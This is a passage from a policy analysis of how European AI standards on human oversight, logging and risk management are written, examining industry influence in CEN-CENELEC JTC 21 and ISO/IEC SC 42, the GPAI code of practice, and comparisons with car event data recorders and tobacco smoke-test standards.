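Road safety regulators took a different approach with event data recorders, the devices that store a car's data in a crash. The US rule, adopted in 2006, lets carmakers decide whether to install a recorder, but any they install must store 15 listed data elements, including speed, braking and whether the driver wore a seat belt. For speed, the original rule required a reading every half second for the five seconds before the crash.

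That rule also defines an event numerically, as a change in the car's speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The recorder must save its data when this happens. An inspector can crash a car in a laboratory and check whether the data is there, but no comparable test is possible for an event defined as "change of states of any type".

The EU has required event data recorders in all new cars and vans since July 2024, under a United Nations regulation that lists the data they must record. Carmakers contribute expertise to such regulations, but governments vote on them, so a manufacturer doesn't set its own level of traceability.

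The comparison has limits. All cars have speed and brakes to record, and a crash is easy to recognise, while AI systems have few measurements in common and no sensor detects an unfair rejection. Official lists also become outdated. The US regulator decided only in December 2024 to extend the recording before a crash from five seconds to 20. European recorders don't serve the individual well either, because EU law requires the data to be anonymous and lets authorities use it only for accident research and analysis.

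The variety of AI systems is a good argument against a single list of what to log, but not against a list for each common use. The AI Act already has one for remote biometric identification. A list for hiring could be just as short, covering the data extracted from the application, the score and cut-off, the version of the tool, and who made the final decision. The provider could still choose what else to record. Because prEN 18229-1 is written for all sectors, such a list would probably need an annex or a standard of its own.

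## Who takes part in writing AI standards

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names or employers of the people who write the European AI standards. Outsiders have only two counts of JTC 21's members, and only one of them shows a majority from business. Members also do not all have the same powers.

| Level | Who takes part | What they can do | Vote on the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working group | Experts whom national standards bodies appoint | Propose, write and dispute the text | None, as the group works by consensus |
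| National mirror committee | Companies, researchers and others who join the national standards body | Agree on the country's comments and position | Indirect, through the country |
| National delegation | Representatives of the national standards body | Present the country's position at JTC 21's plenary meetings | Countries vote, and individuals do not |
| Non-voting participants | Commission officials, EU-funded stakeholder organisations and other partner groups | Attend, comment and advise | None |

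One person can take part at several levels. Suppose an engineer at a cloud company joins the Irish mirror committee, and the Irish standards body appoints her to both a working group and its delegation. She speaks for herself and her employer in the working group, but at the plenary she must present the position agreed in Ireland, even if her employer dislikes it.

### One company in several delegations

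A company can join the national standards body of every EU country where it has a branch, and then ask each body to send the company's employees to JTC 21. Google can therefore join several national bodies, while a small German firm can join only the German one, DIN. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes insiders who said that large companies also pay consultants to sit on committees in countries where the companies have no office.

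A few national bodies publish the membership of their AI committees. Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM were on both the French and the British committee. Industry made up more than half of each, while civil society accounted for 4% of the French members and two of the 89 British members. On the Dutch committee, 30 of the 52 members came from industry, and branches of Philips outnumbered civil society organisations. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's.

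When one company's employees join a working group from several countries, the company's view can look widely shared. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Others confirmed the pattern, including Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC. She had seen experts defend comments by company colleagues from other countries. These recollections don't establish how often this happens.

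Larger countries' votes carry more weight, so a place on the German committee gives a company more influence than one on the Irish committee. *Status and Future Prospects of the Standardization Framework Industry 4.0* (2025) lists the German bodies DIN and DKE among the members with the most voting power. But a company can't cast a country's vote itself. It has to persuade the rest of the national committee. The national members can also reject a working group's text, as they did with the first draft of EN 18286.

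### What it costs to take part

Companies usually pay a membership fee to each national body they join, which is a minor expense for a multinational. Experts typically also pay for their own travel and hotels. Time is often the greatest obstacle for smaller organisations.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) describes how much time standards work takes. The institute, a British research organisation, interviewed people involved in standards work and held a workshop and polls for civil society groups. Its sample was small, partly because the names of JTC 21's experts are generally not public. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented ETUC on the committee, estimated that work on each standard takes two to ten hours a month, with the most work when the group resolves comments. Standards usually take two to five years to develop, and closer to five in a new field such as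 AI.

Someone who wanted to influence the rules on oversight and logging would have to follow at least four drafts: prEN 18229-3 on oversight, prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970 on logging, and prEN 18228 on risk management. At ten hours a month per draft, that is 40 hours a month. If an expert's time costs €75 an hour (an assumed figure), the total is €36,000 a year before travel.

Civil society representatives interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute said they had to attend nearly every meeting to be taken seriously. Some national consumer groups missed meetings and lost their good standing under the national body's rules, so the body disregarded their contributions. In a small poll of groups with relevant expertise that did not take part in JTC 21, none was certain it could spare the time.

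Newcomers also need someone to explain the system to them. In a 2024 survey by a working group of the EU's High-Level Forum on European Standardisation, eight of the 14 member states that answered had no office or contact person to help small firms, societal groups or academics take part (HLF Workstream 3, *Annexes survey results*, 2024). One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents.

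### Two counts of JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory compiled a list of 143 people, mostly by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". The list includes people whom others' posts clearly described as involved, and a few found through other online sources, such as speaker profiles.

| Background | People | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
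| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together account for 78 people on the list, or 55%. Microsoft had four current employees and one recent employee on it. IBM had four current and six former employees, Huawei had four current and two recent employees, and Amazon had two current employees. Google had at least one current employee and two recent ones.

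In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, dated 8 January 2025, the European Commission initially agreed that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It added that such technical work needs industry's input, and that civil society clearly had more experts in this work than in work on other safety laws.

In its later reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry, the European Commission cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness task group launched on 14 March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, and the Commission's reply does not give the response rate.

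The difference could be due to experts missing from Corporate Europe Observatory's count. The Commission said in January 2025 that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. If the total was 200, the count missed 57 of them. The business share would be 39% if none of those 57 worked for companies or consultancies, and 68% if all of them did.

Some kinds of member may be more likely than others to mention JTC 21 online. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act can win clients by advertising a place on the committee, while a civil servant has less to gain. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore seems too confident when it says it sees no reason to assume such a difference.

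The questionnaire replies could also be skewed toward members from outside business. Suppose JTC 21 has 110 members from business and 90 from elsewhere. If 40% of the business members and 60% of the others reply, the others send 54 of the 98 replies, or 55%, though they are only 45% of the committee. Such a difference in response rates is plausible because a survey about inclusiveness, from a group that ETUC leads, may appeal more to people outside business.

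The classification of consultants could also change the result. If all 29 of the "others" in the table are public officials or independents, they and the academics and civil society members make up 65 of the 143 people, or 45%. If seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, that group would have 72 people, a narrow majority. A self-employed consultant could honestly tick "independent" even if her main client was a large technology company.

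*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also describes JTC 21's membership as largely from industry, but it cites earlier work by Kilian and colleagues instead of offering a new count. Both available counts are compatible with a business share of around half. Whether the share is slightly above or below 50% matters little, because working groups decide by consensus.

### Why affiliations are private

Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct as committing participants not to reveal each other's identity or affiliation. But the full sentence, which the European Commission reproduces, applies only when someone uses meeting information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. One non-profit expert said the rules prevented any discussion of who was on the committee, so members may be interpreting the sentence more broadly than its wording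 requires.

A separate rule restricts working documents to the bodies that cooperate in the work. The minutes name the people at each meeting, but only members and a few Commission officials can read them. The internal list of members gives each expert's national standards body but not their employer. In meetings, people hear only a speaker's name and country, and consultants don't have to declare publicly who pays them. So even an expert in a meeting may not know whose interests a colleague represents.

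The European Commission cites personal data protection and copyright as its reasons for withholding the minutes and lists. Data protection is a reasonable ground for not naming every expert, but it would not prevent CEN and CENELEC from publishing the number of experts from each large company. Copyright is a weak reason to withhold that number. The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November with its decision *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), which found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press for more transparency.

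Other standards bodies are more open. *Who shapes Web standards* (2025) analysed participation in the World Wide Web Consortium and found it highly concentrated in a few organisations, sectors and countries. The study could also compare which groups different kinds of organisation join, a comparison that nobody outside JTC 21 can make for the AI standards.

To settle the dispute over JTC 21, CEN and CENELEC would have to publish the questionnaire's response rate and the number of experts by employer, with consultants counted under their main clients. They would also have to report who attends meetings and whose comments enter the text. Some of this information already exists, since according to ETUC the questionnaire covered participants' experience and time commitments as well as the interests they represent. A summary comparing interests with hours worked would be more useful than either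 headcount and wouldn't have to name anyone.

### The EU-funded stakeholder organisations

EU law requires the European standards bodies to encourage and facilitate the participation of groups whose interests they might otherwise neglect. The law also provides funding for one organisation in each of four categories. These organisations can join technical discussions and appeal decisions, but they can't vote on standards. The European Commission reports their average yearly grants, which cover all standardisation work, not only AI.

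| Organisation | Represents | Average yearly EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group and co-chairs the inclusiveness task group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
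| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group |

At the cost assumed above, following the four drafts on oversight, logging and risk would use about a tenth of ETUC's grant. ETUC also has to follow standards on many other subjects, such as workplace safety.

SBS has the most influential of these posts because it leads a working group, and the leader judges whether the group has reached consensus. A different working group drafts the standards on human oversight and logging, but both drafts rely on the provider's risk analysis, so SBS's group affects them indirectly. SBS is an imperfect counterweight to large developers, because small AI providers must meet the same standards and may want a short log just as much as Microsoft does. Of the four organisations, job applicants depend mainly on ETUC and ANEC to represent them.

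SBS and ETUC initiated the inclusiveness task group, which JTC 21 set up in January 2023. It meets monthly and helps produce ETUC's newsletter on AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) calls for an "appropriate balance of interests" but doesn't specify what share each interest should have. After the questionnaire, the group proposed ways to make JTC 21 more inclusive, but these proposals are on the internal platform too.

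Organisations that take part may still have little influence. Saint-Aubin told the Ada Lovelace Institute that after ETUC commented on a 60-page standard, its suggestions appeared in a single footnote. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC said that six years of contributions to another standard changed one line. She also said that appeals take too much work for ANEC to use them as often as it would like. Both accounts come from people who were dissatisfied with the outcome, and neither concerns the current AI drafts. The European Commission reports that EU money covers most of the organisations' costs, but acknowledges that long procedures, the cost of taking part and weak national participation still limit them.

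Groups that specialise in privacy, equality or children's rights don't have a funded category of their own. They can apply to become liaison organisations, which may attend but not vote, but they need members in at least four of the countries represented in CEN and CENELEC. Fewer than a quarter of the groups at the Ada Lovelace Institute's workshop not involved in JTC 21 met this condition.

Access seems to have improved since that study. ETUC reports that Equinet (a network of equality bodies), 5Rights (a children's rights foundation) and ForHumanity (which specialises in auditing AI) attended JTC 21's plenary in November 2025. Others, such as SaferAI, came as members of national delegations. The EU also offers grants to individual experts through its StandICT programme.

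### Who can afford SC 42

The international committee, SC 42, matters for logging because it leads the work on ISO/IEC 24970. Its members are national standards bodies too, and the American body, ANSI, runs its secretariat. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records a meeting near Versailles from 7 to 11 October. For most people outside Europe, attending in person would have meant a long flight and a week in a hotel.

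The four EU-funded organisations have no automatic right to take part in ISO and IEC work. Dornier, the former BEUC representative, told Corporate Europe Observatory that joining the international committees as well would take twice the resources. A large company can send the same expert to both the European and international committees. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) says that small firms and countries in the "Global Majority", a term for Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the richest economies, remain underrepresented in international standards work.

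Sources active on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that Big Tech was almost alone at the international level. In early 2025, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. The only general figures come from a 2004 study, which found that industry and consultants made up half of the participants in ISO's work, and NGOs 3%. The European Commission points out that European experts have had a strong role in some international AI standards, but this doesn't show whether those experts came from companies or civil society.

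Records from the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) suggest that a membership list can be an unreliable guide to who takes part. Its *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* covers the Indian members of the working group responsible for the logging standard. Of the first four people on it, one was still expected to contribute, two had stopped responding and one had asked to leave. In a separate table, BIS names only one Indian contributor to the logging standard. For another project, it lists volunteers from Intel and the Indian software company Infosys who had given no further update.

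### Whether headcount measures dominance

A dominant developer is a company whose market position and resources let it send many experts to many committees over several years. No company dominates JTC 21 by headcount. Microsoft, IBM, Huawei, Amazon and Google together had about 15 current employees on Corporate Europe Observatory's list, or roughly one in ten of the people it found.

That figure leaves out consultants who work for these companies, and it counts someone who never speaks the same as someone who drafts a clause. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. If two of those five worked for the same company, that company would have far more influence than its share of the membership suggests. The October 2025 shortcut gave six delayed drafts to a small group of already active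 experts, which made active participation more important.

Counting industry representatives can also exaggerate the power of large developers, because "industry" includes companies with conflicting interests. More than half of the company representatives on the list worked for European firms, in sectors ranging from telecoms to medical devices, and most of these firms had only one person there. A bank that buys a hiring tool, for example, would benefit from a detailed log, while the tool's provider might prefer a short one.

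A better measure would be each company's share of the drafting, meeting attendance and accepted comments for a particular standard. That share can be high even when the committee as a whole is diverse. Giovannini told the Ada Lovelace Institute about a European standard for lifts whose drafters came mainly from five dominant manufacturers. The drafters chose a colour contrast for the button panels that was too low for visually impaired people, and the Commission refused to cite the standard.

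## Do dominant developers decide what the standards say?

Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, argues that AI providers, not regulators, increasingly set the standards for their own systems. For the EU's standards on oversight and logging, that argument has five premises:

1. The AI Act leaves terms such as "effectively" and "safe state" open.
2. Technical standards settle what those terms mean in practice.
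3. Dominant developers can steer the drafting of the standards.
4. These companies gain from weak wording, or from wording that prescribes steps instead of results.
5. Nobody outside the committees corrects the outcome.

The conclusion depends on all five. A company that could steer the drafting would do little harm if it wanted strict rules, or if it produced a weak draft that the Commission refused to cite.

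The wording of Articles 12 and 14 and their supporting drafts bears out the claims about open terms and the role of standards. In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) reach the same view about bias, writing that the Act "outsources many of its difficult normative questions" to bodies with mainly technical expertise. They also describe a dilemma that other scholars have raised, in which a standards body can either answer such questions itself, arguably without the legitimacy to do so, or seek consensus among people whose interests conflict. A committee in that position may settle on vague wording even if no company has pushed for it.

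Whether anyone corrects a weak standard depends mainly on the Commission and the member states. Checking the claims about steering and motive requires evidence from inside the committees, which is much harder to get.

### Reported ways of steering the drafting

Most of the public evidence on JTC 21 comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standardisation, some of them anonymously. The table separates information in public records from what insiders report.

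| Reported method | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| One company's staff speak for several countries | Membership lists show the same companies on several national committees, and Camille Dornier, formerly of BEUC, saw colleagues support each other across delegations | Presence documented, coordination reported by a named insider |
| A company offers its own policy as a first draft | Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant | Named insider |
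| Companies pay consultants to sit on national committees | Unnamed experts | Anonymous |
| Companies favour existing international standards | JTC 21's chair, and a published chart of its projects | Overlap documented, preference reported by a named insider |
| Companies outlast poorer participants | The chair and ETUC on resources, unnamed experts on deliberate delay | Resource gap reported by named insiders, deliberate delay anonymous |

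Shrishak's account of first drafts is the most relevant to how clauses are worded. He said that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so those who already have a policy "can set the frame". For example, a company might require a recruiter to tick a box confirming that she has reviewed a ranking of applicants. If it proposed that rule as the text on oversight, it would already comply, and anyone who wanted a stricter rule would have to argue for it. But Shrishak didn't identify a clause that began this way, and a university or consumer group with a text ready could gain the same advantage.

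International standards can have a similar effect because they give JTC 21 a text to start from. More than a third of the standards in development were highly similar to ISO/IEC texts, according to a chart that the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, published in autumn 2024. The chart lists an editor for seven of those texts, and six of the editors came from companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM.

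The definition of risk shows how much an inherited text can matter. ISO/IEC standards treat risk as an effect on an organisation's own aims. An expert active in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that this definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights". The expert also said that nobody in SC 42 challenged it until JTC 21 considered it for use under the AI Act. The Commission agreed that it doesn't fit the Act, where risk means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights.

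That expert also described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also JTC 21's editor for it. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable. The push therefore failed, but the dispute delayed work on the European standard by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies cause such delays on purpose to keep the work at the international level, but none of them gave evidence of a plan.

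Companies have also paid for meetings. Microsoft co-hosted a JTC 21 plenary in its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. This support gives the companies goodwill and visibility, but nobody has linked either meeting to a change in a draft.

### What 50 experts told Oxford researchers

A larger set of interviews gives some support to the claim about steering. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, including standards writers, members of competing industry groups, and users of standards in government and business. Their case study was fairness in large language models, and they focused mainly on international bodies such as ISO and IEC, so the interviews provide little evidence about any clause on oversight or logging.

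Several interviewees said certain established technology companies had significant influence. One said Big Tech pays people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Even if 80 hours is an exaggeration, someone working a normal 40-hour week would still have eight times as much time as those experts.

Some interviewees also said that companies place experts on several national committees. This is especially useful in ISO and IEC, where every country has one vote, so winning over the committees of two small countries brings twice as many votes as winning over Germany's. In CEN and CENELEC, larger countries' votes carry more weight. Placing experts on several committees may therefore matter more for logging, where SC 42 leads the work on ISO/IEC 24970, than for the European draft on human oversight.

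Interviewees said, however, that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from standards bodies. These companies have no tradition of standards work and little reason to learn it, since an AI model, unlike an internet router, doesn't need a common standard to function. They prefer newer groups that produce guidance faster. The most influential companies in the committees may therefore be those with decades of standards experience, such as Microsoft and IBM, and not necessarily those with the most capable models.

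The study also offers an innocent explanation for some delays. Efforts to include more people brought in newcomers who couldn't attend regularly and reopened questions the group had nearly settled. One interviewee estimated that a new participant needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the process.

Roberts and Ziosi warn that faster procedures increase the risk of corporate capture because the text gets less scrutiny. In October 2025, the people leading work on several AI standards asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process after the technical boards handed the most delayed drafts to a small group. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they objected that giving the work to "handpicked experts" broke the organisations' own rules. CEN-CENELEC describes the group's members only as "already-active experts",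 so outsiders can't tell whether large companies gained from the change.

Roberts and Ziosi chose interviewees with a wide range of views, so their study can't show how common any of these experiences are. The study does make it less likely that the complaints about JTC 21 come only from a few disappointed participants.

### No public trace in the oversight and logging drafts

To show that a company changed the meaning of oversight, a researcher would need the company's proposal, the clause's wording before and after the proposal, and preferably the group's reasons for accepting the change. As of December 2026, no such record is public for any clause on human oversight, interruptibility or logging.

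The records probably exist, because working groups keep comments and the editors' answers to them. But the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it must refuse public access to experts' contributions, since disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Without access, critics cannot prove their case, nor can companies show that they argued for stronger clauses.

Public information about who leads the drafting doesn't suggest that large developers do. StandICT, the EU programme that gives grants to individual experts, lists five of its fellows as involved in the logging draft, one as chair and two as convenors, who lead a group's discussions. It lists three fellows for the human oversight draft, two of them as convenors. The fellow listed as chair has a project that covers both JTC 21's framework on trustworthy AI and ISO/IEC's work on human oversight, according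 to his StandICT.eu profile, *Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi*.

EU money therefore supports some of the people in charge, in at least one case for work at both the European and the international level. But the lists don't mention employers, and a fellow who works as a consultant could have a large developer as a client. A convenor also has to work with whatever comments arrive. The group sent an early draft of the framework to national experts on 12 November 2024 and asked for comments by 10 December, according to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024). A company with staff on six national committees can meet that deadline more easily than a charity with one part-time expert.

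The drafts alone don't show whether dominant developers decided what they say. The narrow note on traceability in prEN 18229-1 would suit a provider that wants a short log, but drafters who were only staying close to Article 12 could also have written it.

### Would a large developer want weak rules?

The best evidence on motive comes from Hallensleben, who told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders "prefer standards that focus on best practice rather than enforceable requirements". He also said that standards bodies' focus on process "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". His remarks deserve more weight than the anonymous ones because he chaired the committee and spoke under his own name.

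But "many stakeholders" could include small firms and public bodies as well as Microsoft. Hallensleben made a narrower claim about "global players", saying that they want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones. A company that sells the same product in many countries saves money if the rules are the same everywhere, even if they are strict.

The expert active in both committees said that "requirements cost industry a lot of money" and that lobbying often kept ISO/IEC texts from going beyond recommendations. This strategy has limits in the EU, because a standard made up entirely of recommendations would bring no presumption of conformity.

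A large developer also has reasons to want clear rules. If the standard left "effectively" as vague as Article 14 does, a developer with sales of €200 billion that misjudged the word could be fined up to €6 billion. Small companies want clarity too. In a mid-2025 letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, 33 European start-up founders and investors complained that "companies cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form". The letter also shows that a company can use a demand for clear rules to argue for postponing them.

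Strict rules can even help a large developer against smaller competitors. Suppose, using invented figures, that the standard on human oversight requires a test with real reviewers that costs €100,000, and a hiring tool sells for €20,000 a year. A developer with 1,000 customers would spend 0.5% of a year's revenue on the test, while a start-up with ten customers would spend half. The large developer might accept the test, or lobby for it, without caring how many errors the reviewers catch.

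A clear requirement is not always strict, though. A requirement for an override button is clear and cheap to satisfy, while a required catch rate of 80% is just as clear but might force the provider to redesign its product. A developer would probably prefer the button, which brings the presumption of conformity at almost no cost. Critics' usual claim about motive is therefore too broad. Large developers gain from clear requirements that they can meet cheaply, and these will often, but not always, be process requirements.

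People with no product to sell also defend process requirements. Roberts and Ziosi recommend that standards bodies concentrate on procedures and management, because an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write and detailed test methods for advanced AI change faster than that. They would leave the details to more agile organisations, such as government AI safety institutes and industry consortia. This division is reasonable for fast-changing tests, but it works less well for the recruiter in the earlier example, because whether people notice a tool's mistakes will still matter in three years.

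### The case for industry's role

The European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's majority is "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It later added, in a reply to the Ombudsman, that private companies are the main users of harmonised standards, so it is reasonable for these companies to take an active part in writing them.

The argument from expertise is strongest for interruptibility. Only engineers who run large AI systems know how long it takes to cancel jobs across thousands of servers, or which halts would corrupt a customer's data. A committee without them could demand a two-second stop that no system can achieve. For human oversight, much of the relevant knowledge comes from psychologists, who know how to test whether reviewers catch errors, and employers, who know how many files a recruiter handles in a day. For logging, engineers know what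 a system can record, but job applicants and their lawyers know which records they need to contest a rejection. Expertise therefore justifies including developers in the work on all three subjects, but it justifies giving them the largest share of places only on interruptibility.

Companies also disagree with one another. A firm that builds on another company's model wants that company to share information. Model developers also disagree among themselves. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, argued in early 2025 that Europe's key problem is a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation, according to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. US companies were lobbying against the EU's rules at the time.

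Such disagreements protect the public only when they are about the clause in question. A bank and its software supplier may disagree about who stores the logs but agree that rejected applicants should have no access to them.

White and Larsson (2025), in *Who decides what's trustworthy?*, give a more favourable view from inside a national committee. The two Lund University researchers have worked with the Swedish standards body, and say their experience there "does not support (but neither does it disprove)" Corporate Europe Observatory's claims. They say that some companies try to undermine the rules while others seek a competitive advantage or pursue ethical aims, and that standards come out of conflict and compromise between them. They also accept that large technology companies openly oppose EU law and subtly shape it.

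The two researchers sat on only one of 34 national committees, and a company that concentrated on Germany and France might go unnoticed in Stockholm. But they had first-hand experience and no evident reason to defend Microsoft. Civil society experts also told Corporate Europe Observatory that their own work was making a positive difference in the working groups, which would be hard to explain if a few companies controlled the text.

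### The code of practice: independent authors, similar pressure

If rules are weak because company employees draft them, independent experts should draft stronger ones. The EU tried this with the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, two months late (Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025)).

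Some in industry thought this arrangement put them at a disadvantage. In January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, called the second draft "overly prescriptive" and noted that members of civil society led the working groups.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, describes the process differently. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, and US companies made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees. The roughly 350 other organisations couldn't attend these workshops and, according to participants, never received the minutes. In the larger meetings, they had to submit questions in advance and couldn't unmute themselves. Civil society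 got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers said only minor changes were possible.

The second draft listed "systemic risks" that developers must assess and reduce, including large-scale illegal discrimination and loss of human oversight. Google and Microsoft, in papers with identical wording, asked for addressing the discrimination risk to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. The drafts also became weaker on copyright, replacing a ban on infringing uses with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" against infringing output.

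The public has a company's request on discrimination and the text from before and after that request. It has no such record for JTC 21. The sequence strongly suggests that the lobbying worked, but doesn't prove it. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models, and much simpler systems also discriminate, so the chairs could have concluded on their own that discrimination doesn't fit the definition.

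The entry on human oversight fared better, as the final code includes a similar risk called "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Developers who sign the safety chapter must always assess this risk and three others. Loss of control concerns dangerous behaviour by the model itself, so it wouldn't help a recruiter override a ranking, but it is the closest thing in the code to Article 14.

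It may have survived because developers cared more about other clauses. A non-profit participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation and risk mitigation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The code is therefore weak evidence of how hard developers would fight an oversight clause that forced them to redesign a product.

Because the code is voluntary, developers could also threaten not to sign it. Meta said it wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would. The US government added to the pressure with a letter to the Commission, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). The chairs didn't give the industry everything it wanted. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, complained that the final version "still imposes a disproportionate burden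 on AI providers". Meta refused to sign it, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft did.

Companies can't threaten JTC 21 with a refusal to sign, because a harmonised standard needs no company's signature. But its working groups need consensus, and a company that keeps objecting can hold up a text until the others give way. Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, compares the Act with the code and sees a growing role for technology platforms as "co-stewards of regulation", with a risk of capture. The lobbying over the code supports that concern, since developers influenced the text without drafting it. That lobbying was easier to detect than lobbying in JTC 21 because the code's drafts were public.

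Independent authors also wrote process requirements. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the final code's rules on who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. Developers must assign four kinds of responsibility, including "risk oversight", provide appropriate resources and promote a "healthy risk culture". The Commission was still publishing advice on how to interpret these duties more than a year after the code's publication. If prEN 18229-3 turns out to require a test for automation bias but no particular result, the wording alone won't show that a developer was responsible for it.

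## Fights over definitions: cigarette smoke tests and Do Not Track

The records that could show who shaped the AI drafts are confidential, but two older fights over definitions left public records. In both, companies helped define the word that was supposed to restrain them. American lawsuits in the 1990s forced tobacco companies to release internal documents, some of them about the test that measures tar in cigarette smoke. A group that tried to define "tracking" on the web argued on a public mailing list.

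### How a machine smokes a cigarette

The EU's tobacco directive, Directive 2014/40/EU, limits a cigarette's emissions to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 milligram of nicotine and 10 milligrams of carbon monoxide. It defines emissions as the substances a product releases when someone consumes it "as intended". Laboratories measure them with a machine that follows ISO standards. The machine takes a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute until the cigarette has burned down to a set length. A pad catches the particles in the smoke, and the laboratory calculates tar as the weight of those particles minus the water and nicotine.

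Many filters have rings of tiny holes that let in air, which dilutes the smoke. The holes stay open on the ISO machine, but a smoker's lips and fingers often cover some of them. If 80% of the machine's 35-millilitre puff enters through the holes, the puff contains 28 millilitres of air and only 7 of smoke. A smoker who covers all the holes gets 35 millilitres of smoke, five times as much. If she also takes a 55-millilitre puff, she gets nearly eight times as much.

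The Dutch public health institute RIVM tested cigarettes with the holes covered and found up to 26 times the "official norm" for tar, according to DutchNews.nl (2022). This probably means 26 times a brand's official reading, for example 26 milligrams from a cigarette rated at 1 milligram, because 26 times the legal limit would be 260 milligrams of tar from less than a gram of tobacco. RIVM's machine also took larger and more frequent puffs than the ISO routine, so the covered holes don't explain the whole difference.

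RIVM's test doesn't imitate smoking perfectly either, because it covers every hole in the filter and few smokers do. Defenders of the ISO method point out that no single routine can match all smokers, and that a fixed one at least lets regulators compare brands. But that comparison is also unreliable, because a cigarette with many holes gets a much lower reading than one with few, and a smoker can cancel most of the difference by covering the holes with her fingers.

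### Who wrote the smoke test

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a regulator, specified the first standard smoking test in 1966, before ventilated filters became common. CORESTA, a research association of the tobacco industry, published a similar method in 1969 and spent years comparing results between laboratories. ISO adopted a common method in 1991.

National standards bodies formally decided what went into the ISO standard. In *Whose standard is it, anyway?*, Bialous and Yach examined tobacco company documents released after the American lawsuits. They found that the industry, working through CORESTA, played a major role in producing the evidence and proposing the texts that became ISO standards, including the one for tar and nicotine. Bialous and Yach both worked on tobacco control at the World Health Organization, so they were not neutral, but they relied on the companies' own documents.

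Companies seem to have designed cigarettes that did well on an existing test, and then supplied most of the expertise for deciding whether the test was still good enough. The documents don't show that the industry invented a false test.

EU legislators made the ISO method compulsory by naming it in the directive. To guard against industry influence, they required approved laboratories to verify the measurements and barred tobacco companies from owning or controlling those laboratories. But an independent laboratory that follows the method correctly will still leave the filter's ventilation holes open. The directive also bans tar and nicotine figures from cigarette packs because they mislead consumers, yet it uses the same figures to decide which cigarettes are legal. In 2018 ISO published a second method, with larger puffs and blocked holes, but the EU limits still depend on the old one.

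### The Dutch court case

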